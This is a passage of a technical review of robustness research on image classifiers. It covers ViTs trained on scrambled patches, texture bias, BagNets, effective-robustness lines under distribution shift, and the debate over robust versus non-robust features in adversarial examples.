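The line does not fit every distribution shift. Models that detected tumours in tissue images with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, the line explained only 44% of the variation, one of the worst fits, though the fits were better for ImageNet-C. The 22.7-point loss in Qin and colleagues' experiment also comes from Gaussian noise, so it is harder to tell how much of that loss the lower in-distribution accuracy would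 predict.

Miller and colleagues also offer a simple theory of why a line appears. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud with centre $y\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, and a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ separates them. Its accuracy satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) = \frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

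Now let the shift multiply the class signal $\mu$ by a factor $\alpha$, multiply the spread by $\gamma$, and move the centres by a distance $\beta_0$ in a random direction $\Delta$. The new accuracy satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) + \frac{\beta_0}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

With many input dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero. This leaves a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier.

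The theory assumes that the shift weakens the whole signal by the same factor. A change from photographs to embroidery probably does not, since it replaces the texture and keeps most of the outline. To allow for this, the model can give the surviving features a factor $\alpha_s$ and the arrangement a factor $\alpha_a$. A classifier that uses only the surviving features then has slope $\alpha_s/\gamma$, one that uses only the arrangement has slope $\alpha_a/\gamma$, and one that uses both has a slope in between. If $\alpha_s$ is smaller than $\alpha_a$, a model trained on scrambled images should be less accurate under shift than an ordinary model with the same in-distribution accuracy. This lower effective robustness is a more precise version of the claim that the surviving features are non-robust under shift.

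### How much loss a 5-point drop predicts

On the logit scale, the drop from 84.1% to 79.1% is a step of about 0.33. The predicted loss on ImageNet-R depends on the slope of the line for ordinary ViTs, which Qin and colleagues do not report. Assuming that the baseline scores 37%, a rough calculation gives the following:

| Slope of the line | Predicted loss on ImageNet-R | Part of the 17 points left over |
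|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 7 points | about 10 points |
| 2 | about 14 points | about 3 points |
| 2.5 | about 17 points | none |

The lower in-distribution accuracy could therefore account for anywhere from less than half of the loss to all of it. Even the shallowest of these lines predicts a loss of more than 5 points, because the same step on the logit scale corresponds to more percentage points near 37% than near 84%. Any model that has become slightly worse should therefore be expected to lose more points on the shifted set than in distribution.

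A proper calculation would also start from accuracy on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R. The P-Shuffle model loses 5 points of accuracy across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but it might lose more or less on those 200.

The 12.2-point loss on ImageNet-A is weak evidence about the surviving features, because a small drop in standard accuracy can go with a very large drop on ImageNet-A, whatever features a model uses. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower standard accuracy than a ResNet-50, the network used to select the ImageNet-A images, score close to chance on ImageNet-A, and that scores climb steeply above that point.

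### An ordinary model with the same accuracy

Qin and colleagues pre-trained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1k with Rand-Augment, keeping the image patches in their normal order, and it reached the same in-distribution accuracy as the P-Shuffle model, 79.1%. It scored 23.0% on ImageNet-R, and the P-Shuffle model, at an estimated 17% to 22%, is only slightly to moderately worse. The ViT-B/16 comes from a separate experiment, and Qin and colleagues do not make this comparison themselves.

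The differences between models can be set side by side without estimating any scores.

| | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k pre-training | 84.4% | 28.7% | 38.7% |
| Ordinary ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1k pre-training | 79.1% | 7.2% | 23.0% |
| Difference between these two | −5.3 | −21.5 | −15.7 |
| P-Shuffle model minus its baseline | −5 | −12.2 | −17 |

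Two ordinary ViTs that differ by about 5 points on ImageNet-1k differ by almost 16 on ImageNet-R, nearly as much as the P-Shuffle model and its baseline. On ImageNet-A they differ by far more. Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that scrambling the training images lowers accuracy under distribution shift by little more than the lower in-distribution accuracy would predict.

But they should not be taken at face value, because the two ordinary models had different pre-training data. The P-Shuffle model seems to have had the advantage of ImageNet-21k, while the ordinary model at 79.1% had only ImageNet-1k. More varied data can improve accuracy under shift by more than the gain in standard accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 2.1 points for a CNN trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, although another CNN, trained on 300 million images, had slightly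 less than none. If the larger dataset helps in this way on renditions, an ordinary ViT with ImageNet-21k pre-training and 79.1% accuracy would score above 23.0% on ImageNet-R. The P-Shuffle model would then look considerably worse for its accuracy than it does here. (Rand-Augment is a smaller confound. Without it, the ViT with ImageNet-1k pre-training scored 20.3% on ImageNet-R.)

The comparison still casts doubt on whether losing half of the baseline's accuracy shows that a model uses non-robust features, because an ordinary model with the patches in the right order can lose almost the same amount.

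### The control that would settle it

The missing control is an ordinary ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-21k pre-training and the baseline's training settings, deliberately weakened to 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet-1k. Training it on fewer images would be a natural way to do this, since Miller and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that this moves a model along the line. Stopping the fine-tuning early would take less compute but be riskier. Miller and colleagues mention concurrent work in which pre-trained models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness during fine-tuning, so a model stopped halfway might be unusually robust for its accuracy.

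Several such models, with in-distribution accuracies between about 75% and 84%, would show how ImageNet-R accuracy varies with in-distribution accuracy for this architecture and pre-training set. If the control with 79.1% in-distribution accuracy scored about 20% on ImageNet-R, the lower in-distribution accuracy would explain the P-Shuffle model's loss, and the result would no longer be evidence against the features that survive scrambling. If the control scored 30%, around 10 points of the loss would be due to training on scrambled images.

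That second outcome would show that a ViT restricted to the features that survive scrambling is less robust under distribution shift than its accuracy on ordinary photographs suggests. It would leave open whether those features mislead the model or the model simply lacks the spatial arrangement.

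## What the surviving features are

Whether the features that survive scrambling can mislead a model depends on what they are. Shuffling an image in blocks of 32 pixels preserves its colours, almost all of its fine detail, the object's surface texture and small parts, and the background. A ViT could use any of these, but many experiments show only that one of them is enough for good accuracy, not that an ordinary model uses it.

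### Texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested how networks and people classify images whose texture and shape match different classes. The paper defines a texture as a region with the same statistics throughout, such as elephant skin. A picture crammed with bottles also counts as a texture, although a single bottle does not.

These conflict images were made with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. The best-known example has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% and divided almost all of the rest between a lemur and a black swan.

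In an experiment with 1,280 conflict images from 16 categories, only answers that matched either the shape or the texture counted. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers, and the ResNet-50 in 22.1%. The network chose the texture in the other 77.9%, a score that Qin and colleagues call "texture accuracy".

Qin and colleagues gave the same test to the ViTs they had trained only on scrambled images. These models' texture accuracy was 4.9 to 31.1 percentage points higher than the baseline's. These seem to be the largest differences within the P-Shuffle, P-Rotate and P-Infill groups, so some models may have gained less. Qin and colleagues concluded that the surviving features overlap with texture bias.

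The score is a ratio, however, so it can rise even if a model does not use texture any more than before:

$$\text{texture accuracy} = \frac{T}{T+S}$$

$T$ is the number of conflict images that the model classifies by texture, and $S$ is the number that it classifies by shape. Suppose an ordinary ViT classifies 600 images by texture and 400 by shape, which gives 60%. A second model that classifies the same 600 by texture but only 100 by shape scores 86%. Shuffled training images contain no intact outlines, so a ViT trained on them should have a lower $S$. Qin and colleagues report only the ratio, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from a rise in $T$.

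Ordinary ViTs' scores are better evidence that they use texture. ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-1k has a texture accuracy of 71.7%, which negative augmentation lowers to 66.5%. With ImageNet-21k pre-training and Rand-Augment, it scores 57.5%. Both models choose texture more often than shape, whereas people choose texture about 4% of the time.

### Small object parts

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that can use only small regions of an image. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s with most of the 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters, so that no feature depends on more than a small square of the image. The network turns each square $x_p$ into 2,048 numbers $f(x_p)$, calculates a score for every class from them, and averages the scores over all $N$ squares:

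$$\text{score}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c^\top f(x_p)$$

The average doesn't depend on the order of the squares, and each square contributes to it independently of the others. A picture of five loose wheels would therefore be stronger evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle.

With squares 33 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, the correct class was among the model's five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of the ImageNet test images. With 17-pixel squares, this top-5 accuracy was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. A 17-pixel square covers 7.6% of the image's width, nearly the same fraction as a 32-pixel block in the 384-pixel images that Qin and colleagues used (8.3%). Regions of this size therefore contain enough information to classify images fairly accurately, even if the model never compares one region with another.

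Because the scores add up, Brendel and Bethge could look up which squares provided the evidence. Eyes and legs were important for animals, and beaks for flamingos. For the tench, a large fish, the best evidence was often a set of fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The model labeled one photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because of some green cucumber with apple-like edges.

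BagNets can only use small regions of an image. To test a network without that restriction, Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with an algorithm that preserves the statistics of local features in VGG-16, an older CNN. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images much harder to recognize. Deeper CNNs combined distant parts of the image more than VGG-16 did, so the result may not carry over to them, let alone to ViTs.

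Geirhos and colleagues used BagNets to examine what happens to local information when the style changes. They created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. The table gives top-5 accuracies.

| Model | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on stylised images | Trained and tested on stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% |
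| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% |

The 17-pixel BagNet reaches only 29.3% even when it trains on stylised images, so the repainting must have destroyed most of the class information in small regions. The ResNet-50 gets 79.0% after training on stylised images, so larger regions still contain the information. The ImageNet-trained version makes little use of it, and its score of 16.4% is thus mostly due to the features it learned. These networks are CNNs, and the repainting is a harsher change than the renditions in ImageNet-R because it deliberately makes texture uninformative, but the ResNet-50 is still an example of a network that fails under a shift because it learned the wrong features when better ones were available in the image.

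### Fine detail and colour

Shuffling also preserves high spatial frequencies, or rapid changes in brightness from one pixel to the next. In one experiment, researchers trained and tested models on ImageNet photographs using an extreme high-pass filter that left only this fine detail. The filtered images look uniformly grey to people, yet the models reached 50% top-1 accuracy. The detail becomes visible when software amplifies the contrast, so people miss it at least partly because it is faint.

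These models could learn only from fine detail. Another experiment tested a normally trained model by adding a wave pattern of a single frequency to every test image. Low-frequency waves had little effect, but medium- and high-frequency waves caused many more mistakes, which suggests that fine detail also affects the model's predictions on ordinary images. This may be less true of ViTs, since Naseer and colleagues cite a study by Shao and colleagues in which high-frequency changes affected ViTs less than CNNs.

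In an ImageNet-R example from Qin and colleagues, an ordinary ViT labels a cartoon axolotl a goldfish, apparently because of its colour. It also labels a starfish an ocarina, which they attribute to a local resemblance. The model's attention was on the object in both cases, but this did not prevent the mistakes. These are two selected images, and the explanations are the researchers' interpretation.

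Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of colour more systematically by turning pictures grey. A ViT kept 98% of its accuracy on their 16-category task. When they removed shape and texture and left only colour, CNNs lost nearly all of their accuracy. Colour may decide the prediction in cases like the axolotl, but it cannot explain much of the accuracy on shuffled images.

### Cues outside the object

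P-Shuffle leaves the background in the image, and P-Infill often leaves little besides the background. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure how much a ViT uses patches outside the object. It distinguishes core features, which belong to the object, from non-core features, which only tend to occur with it.

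Their method removes one patch token at a time. A ViT accepts any number of tokens, so there is no need to paint over the patch with grey or black, which could itself confuse the model. If $\hat{y}$ is the probability of the correct class for the full image and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ the probability without token $k$, the influence of that token is

$$z_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

They then divide the largest influence outside the object's bounding box by the largest influence inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

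For ImageNet images that all three ViTs classified correctly, the ratio averaged 0.64 for a ViT-B/16 trained on labels and 0.35 for DINO, a self-supervised model with the same architecture. The label-trained model usually gets its strongest evidence from inside the box, but the area outside it also matters, particularly for small objects. The average was 0.88 for objects that covered at most 40 of the 196 patches, and 1.63 for small objects in images that at least one of the models got wrong.

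Among correctly classified images, the space bar (4.99), puck (3.84) and ping-pong ball (3.35) classes had the highest ratios. Kang and colleagues also found images in which the most influential patches lay on a watermark. In sports photographs, the models often focused on the players rather than the ball.

A high ratio does not always indicate a bad cue. The box for a space bar excludes the rest of the keyboard, which a person would also use to identify the space bar. In one rapeseed photograph, the box covers only a few plants, so the rest of the crop counts as background. Kang and colleagues therefore treat the ratio as a proxy for reliance on spurious features, and they have not checked it against known cases. The method can also miss background cues. If fifty patches of grass all provide the same evidence, removing one barely changes the probability, so the grass appears to have no influence.

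### Why texture is not the whole explanation

The evidence suggests that texture bias is not the main reason ViTs tolerate shuffling. Naseer and colleagues found that DeiT-S chooses the shape in conflict images more often than a ResNet-50 of similar size, and DeiT models also keep more of their accuracy on shuffled images than CNNs do. If texture bias were the main reason, models with a stronger texture bias should tolerate shuffling better. Some of the DeiT models' tolerance may come from the alignment of blocks with patches.

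Texture is nevertheless useful to a ViT. When Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT-S on Stylized-ImageNet, it classified images by shape in 93% of its decisions, close to the human figure, but its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 52.5%. They left out the usual data augmentation to keep training stable, which probably explains some of the low accuracy.

Burgert and colleagues doubt that conflict images measure texture bias, and their objections apply equally to the texture scores of Qin and colleagues. Style transfer carries over colour and pieces of contour along with the texture. It also covers both the object and the background, so the image contains more evidence for the texture class than for the shape class. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

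Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than setting two against each other, and measured the share of accuracy that remained. They shuffled the image in a 6 by 6 grid to suppress local shape, smoothed it with an edge-preserving filter to suppress texture, and turned it grey to suppress colour.

| | Shuffled | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 98% | 100% |
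| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP ViT | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and that ViTs are not inherently more shape-oriented, since the ViT does about as well as a ResNet-50 with modern training. The blocks in this test are about 37 pixels wide and do not line up with the 16-pixel patches, so alignment did not help the ViT.

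The columns are not directly comparable because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' metrics, shuffling leaves only about 18% of the shape information, while a nearly identical smoothing filter leaves 52% of the texture. A filter that removed as much texture as shuffling removes shape would presumably reduce accuracy more. The table does show that a ViT can lose about half of the texture with little loss of accuracy.

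This is compatible with a texture accuracy of 57.5% or 71.7%. Texture and shape agree in an ordinary photograph, so a model can still classify the image when either becomes weaker. In conflict images, texture and shape indicate different classes, and a ViT may then classify by texture even though it could have recognised the shape.

### Whether the features mean anything to people

Fur and a dog's nose do not fit Qin and colleagues' description of the surviving features as "generally not indicative of the semantic class to humans". Geirhos and colleagues showed people textures alone, such as skin or fur, and they recognised almost all of them. The test was easy, because the researchers had selected textures that four CNNs classified correctly, and some showed many copies of an object. When an image combines a cat's shape with elephant skin, people evidently choose the cat because shape outweighs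 texture for them, even though they can recognise the skin.

Some classes can be recognised almost entirely by their local pattern. Burgert and colleagues found that shuffling reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy unusually little on corn, spider's webs, zebras and stone walls. A shuffled stone wall still looks like a stone wall, so a model is right to label it as one.

The description fits the nearly invisible detail in high-pass images much better. The fingers around a tench are harder to classify. Anyone can see them, and an angler might even guess the fish from them, but they are not part of the fish. A watermark is just as visible and is unrelated to the object.

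Features that people understand, such as the pasture behind a cow, can still fail under distribution shift, and so can features of the object itself. The pattern of a flamingo's feathers is as much a part of the bird as its beak, but a cartoonist will probably draw the beak and leave out the pattern. The argument about robustness therefore depends on whether a feature still predicts the class after the shift, not on whether people understand it. Scrambling does not separate features that way, because a single block can contain both the beak and the feathers. Training a ViT not to use whatever survives scrambling may teach it to ignore the watermark, but may also make it give less weight to the beak.

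## Robust and non-robust features in research on adversarial examples

Two years before Qin and colleagues trained ViTs on scrambled images, Ilyas and colleagues used a similar strategy to study whether adversarial attacks, the tiny perturbations that fool a classifier, exploit flaws in the network or real regularities in the data. They built training sets in which only one kind of feature predicted the label, trained networks on them, and tested the networks on ordinary images. Their networks were CNNs, but their definitions of robust and non-robust features apply to any image classifier.

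### Definitions that include an attacker

The definitions cover the case of two classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training distribution. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature points to the right class, so the average measures the correlation between feature and label. The feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the average stays at or above $\gamma$ when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image:

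$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes, such as all changes below a certain size. A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero, but not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$, so its average under attack is negative and the attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong class. The same feature can be robust for one choice of $\Delta$ and non-robust for another.

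Ordinary training has no reason to prefer robust features. Suppose a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight $w_f$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and predicts the sign of the sum. The simplest loss for training it is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b + \sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big]$$

Raising $w_f$ lowers this loss at the rate $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)]$, which is the feature's usefulness. This rate does not depend on how the feature behaves under attack, so training gives a faint pixel pattern as much weight as an equally predictive beak.

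Adversarial training minimises a different quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each training image, an algorithm searches for the permitted change that raises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ the most, and the network learns from the changed image. The usual algorithm is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in a direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. If a permitted change can reverse a feature, relying on that feature increases the loss, so the network learns to give it less weight.

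### An example with two features

Suppose each image consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are independent given the label $y$. The first has a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation 1. The second has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 0.05, so its signal is much fainter but also much less noisy.

The best classifier weights each number by its mean divided by its variance, which gives $x_1 + 40x_2$. This score has mean $5y$ and variance 5, so its sign is right with probability $\Phi(5/\sqrt{5})$, or 98.7%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An attacker who may move each number by 0.2 can push the score $0.2 \times (1 + 40) = 8.2$ in the wrong direction. This changes the mean to $-3.2y$, and accuracy falls to 7.6%.

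| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ only | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| $x_2$ only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Both | 98.7% | 7.6% |

After scaling to variance 1, $x_1$ has a usefulness of 0.71 and $x_2$ of 0.89, so ordinary training favours $x_2$. Under attack, their usefulness falls to 0.57 and −0.89. Adversarial training of a linear classifier would drop $x_2$, because the attacker can always do more damage through it than it contributes. Dropping it lowers ordinary accuracy by 14.6 percentage points.

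In the example, a step of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation for $x_1$ but four standard deviations for $x_2$. Both steps use the same amount of the attacker's budget, but the classifier measures each one relative to the spread of the data, which it has learned. Ilyas and colleagues prove more generally that, for two classes with Gaussian distributions in any number of dimensions, an attack's effect depends on this mismatch between the two ways of measuring distance. For a fixed total variance, the effect is smallest when the data spread equally in all directions.

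In the theory, a robustly trained classifier still learns the correct class centres, but it overestimates the spread of the data, by more as the attacker's budget grows. For example, if it estimated the standard deviation of $x_2$ as 0.5 instead of 0.05, the weight of $x_2$ would drop from 40 to 0.4. The theory does not establish that photographs contain features like $x_2$, so Ilyas and colleagues tested that with experiments.

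### Training sets with one kind of feature

Because nobody can list a network's features and delete the non-robust ones, Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to edit the images in CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

To build the robust dataset, they first trained a ResNet-50 adversarially. For a training image of a ship, for example, they started from a randomly chosen image, such as one of a frog, and adjusted its pixels until the network's last layer before classification had nearly the same values as for the ship. They labeled the result "ship". Features that the robust network uses then match the label, while any others come from the frog image and should not correlate with the label. They built the non-robust dataset the same way but with an ordinarily trained network, and its images mostly still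 look like the starting images.

They then trained new networks on these datasets in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images. Attack size in the table is the Euclidean length of the change to the image, with colour values from 0 to 1. A length of 0.5 corresponds to changing every colour value by about 2 steps out of 255.

| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
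|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust dataset, ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust dataset, ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

With only the data changed, ordinary training produced a moderately robust network. This network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one, and later critics focused on this gap.

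### Images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues built two further datasets to test whether non-robust features alone are enough to learn from. For each image, they chose a target class and computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict it. They then labelled the perturbed image with the target class, so an image that still looks like a dog to a person might be labelled "ship".

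The random-target dataset assigns each image a random target class, while the deterministic-target dataset always uses the next class in the list, so all dogs get the same wrong label. New networks were trained on these images and then tested on ordinary images with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
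| Deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet has no such simple baseline, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes it draws on are dogs. The networks had learned to recognise real ships from pictures of other things labelled "ship", so the perturbations must contain something that also helps identify real ships.

The two-feature example shows why deterministic targets are the stronger test. Let $t$ be the new label, and let the attacker move both numbers by 0.2 towards it. With random targets, the original $y$ has no relation to $t$, but the attack shifts the average of $x_1$ to $0.2t$. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ can learn from this weak correlation that positive values mean class 1, and it would be right 84.1% of the time on the original data. Good accuracy after training on random targets may therefore come from a robust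 feature.

With deterministic targets, $t = -y$. The average of $x_1$ is now $-0.8t$, so the robust feature points to the class opposite the target, and the attack is too small to reverse this. The average of $x_2$ is $0.1t$. The best classifier for these relabelled data has weights of −0.8 on $x_1$ and 40 on $x_2$, and it is right on 93.1% of the original data, entirely because of $x_2$. A classifier that learned only from $x_1$ would be right on 15.9%.

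The networks trained on deterministic targets could similarly have learned that a picture of a dog means "ship". Ilyas and colleagues checked this by also testing one against the shifted labels. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it agreed with the correct labels 43.7% of the time and with the shifted ones 16.2% of the time. When they computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. The perturbations from the robust network apparently contained few useful non-robust features, so the new network learned from the visible objects.

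Unlike the P-Shuffle experiment, this design shows which features a network learns when two kinds are available and disagree.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested the two networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set with a slight distribution shift. The random-target network scored 55% and the deterministic-target network 44%, both higher than their CIFAR-10 accuracy would predict. Features that are not robust to perturbation can evidently still work on new photographs.

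### Leakage of robust features

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of the random-target result could come from robust features. He trained a linear model on only ten features from a robust classifier, all linear so that he could verify their robustness mathematically. The model reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set with random targets and 6.8%, which is below chance, with deterministic targets.

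Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, which is the Restricted ImageNet result. The corresponding CIFAR-10 accuracy is 63.3%, so the leak is proportionally larger than his comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also only a lower bound, since nonlinear robust features could leak more. A control by Ilyas and colleagues fits the leakage explanation, because random targets computed on a robust network still gave 25.2% accuracy.

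Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the concern in *Discussion and Author Responses* and say that it was a main reason for building the deterministic-target dataset. Goh found no leakage in that dataset. The 63.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence for useful non-robust features, and the 43.7%, though lower, is much better evidence.

### Problems with the definition

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh argues that the formal definition includes features that it should not. For a linear feature with weights $a$ and an attack of size $\varepsilon$, he splits the usefulness under attack into two terms:

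$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a \rVert_*}{\lVert a \rVert_\Sigma}$$

The first term is the ordinary usefulness. In the second, $\lVert a \rVert_*$ measures how far the attacker can move the weighted sum per unit of attack, and $\lVert a \rVert_\Sigma$ is the sum's usual spread over the data. A feature is therefore fragile if its weights are large but its value varies little between images.

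Goh examined the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. None was both useful and non-robust, but he could combine them into features that were. One way was to add up many weak, non-robust features, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. Another was to mix a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one.

To see the problem with such a mixture, add a third number $x_3$ to the earlier example, with mean 0 for both classes and standard deviation 0.05. The feature $x_1 + 20x_3$ has mean $y$, so it is useful. An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.2 can shift the feature by up to 4.2, so it is also non-robust. But all its information about the class comes from $x_1$, which is robust.

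Engstrom and colleagues accept that their framework allows this, but argue that their experiment rules it out as an explanation. On the deterministic-target images, the attack would flip only the useless part, while the useful part would still indicate the original class. A network trained on these images would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label and fail on the test set. The 43.7% test accuracy therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition states.

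Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls this definition of non-robust features vacuous. He points out that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the real data and differs only on perturbed images, so every dataset has non-robust features, whatever its structure. The definition is informative only if it restricts which functions count as features, for example to those that networks learn. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that a better definition is needed.

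### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran mainly argues that some adversarial examples exploit a quirk of one trained network and contain nothing useful about the target class. He created such examples by requiring each perturbation to make the attacked network predict the target class, as in the usual attack, while ten other networks, trained separately on the same data, still predicted the correct one. He then repeated the deterministic-target experiment with these images. The table gives his results for attacks of Euclidean size 2.5, five times the size Ilyas and colleagues used.

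| | Ordinary PGD attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| New network's agreement with correct labels | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| New network's agreement with shifted labels | 27.3% | 70.8% |

The last two rows describe networks trained on the relabelled adversarial images. The network trained on images from Nakkiran's attack learned from the visible objects rather than the perturbations, so these perturbations seem to contain no features that help classify ordinary images.

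He also describes a dataset with no plausible non-robust features. The images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand very large attacks on this task. But after a ResNet18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 in each pixel flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, which suggests that memorising the wrong labels made it fragile.

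Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from features. Their argument requires only that some do, because networks would then remain vulnerable even if every bug were fixed. They also see Nakkiran's data as support for their view that attacks transfer between networks because separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features. His examples do not transfer, and a new network learns nothing from them.

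Researchers now largely agree that both kinds exist but still dispute their relative importance. In the reply, Engstrom and colleagues point out that their deterministic-target network relied more on non-robust features than on robust ones, 43.7% to 16.2%. This result depends on the attack. When Nakkiran used ordinary PGD, which could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, the new network agreed with the correct labels on 23.7% of images and with the shifted ones on 40.4%, so it had learned more from the visible objects than from the perturbations.

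Another commenter, Eric Wallace, showed that networks can also learn from wrong labels without any adversarial perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues offer a possible explanation. A mediocre network might label every picture with a green background "frog", and a new network trained on those labels would learn to associate green with frogs, which is often correct. Learning from apparently wrong labels therefore shows that the labels contain information about real features, but it doesn't by itself show that those features are non-robust, because a small perturbation doesn't remove a feature like a green background.

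### Entangled features

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A small perturbation can fake or erase such a piece, even though a larger pattern that includes it is robust. This proposal differs from the usual picture of non-robust features as statistical patterns that have nothing to do with what people see.

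They tested this by combining two of Ilyas and colleagues' constructions. They trained networks on wrongly labelled adversarial images, so that only non-robust features were useful for predicting the labels, and then evaluated them on images rebuilt from the features of a robust network. If robust and non-robust features respond to separate patterns, the networks should do no better than chance on these images.

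On CIFAR-10, the network trained on random targets scored 21% to 23% on images rebuilt with robust networks, compared with 10% for guessing. Leakage could explain this, so the better test is the deterministic-target network, which scored only 11% to 14%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the deterministic-target network scored 22% to 24%, compared with about 11% for guessing. Robust features lower this network's accuracy, so its scores probably understate the overlap. The evidence for entanglement is still weak on CIFAR-10 and clearer on the ImageNet images.

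Entanglement does not conflict with the claim that non-robust features are useful. It does weaken the claim that they are incomprehensible to people.

### Whether the features help in other kinds of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should help regardless of the training method. Ilyas and colleagues had tested only supervised training, which uses labels. Li and colleagues added three self-supervised methods: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which remove noise.

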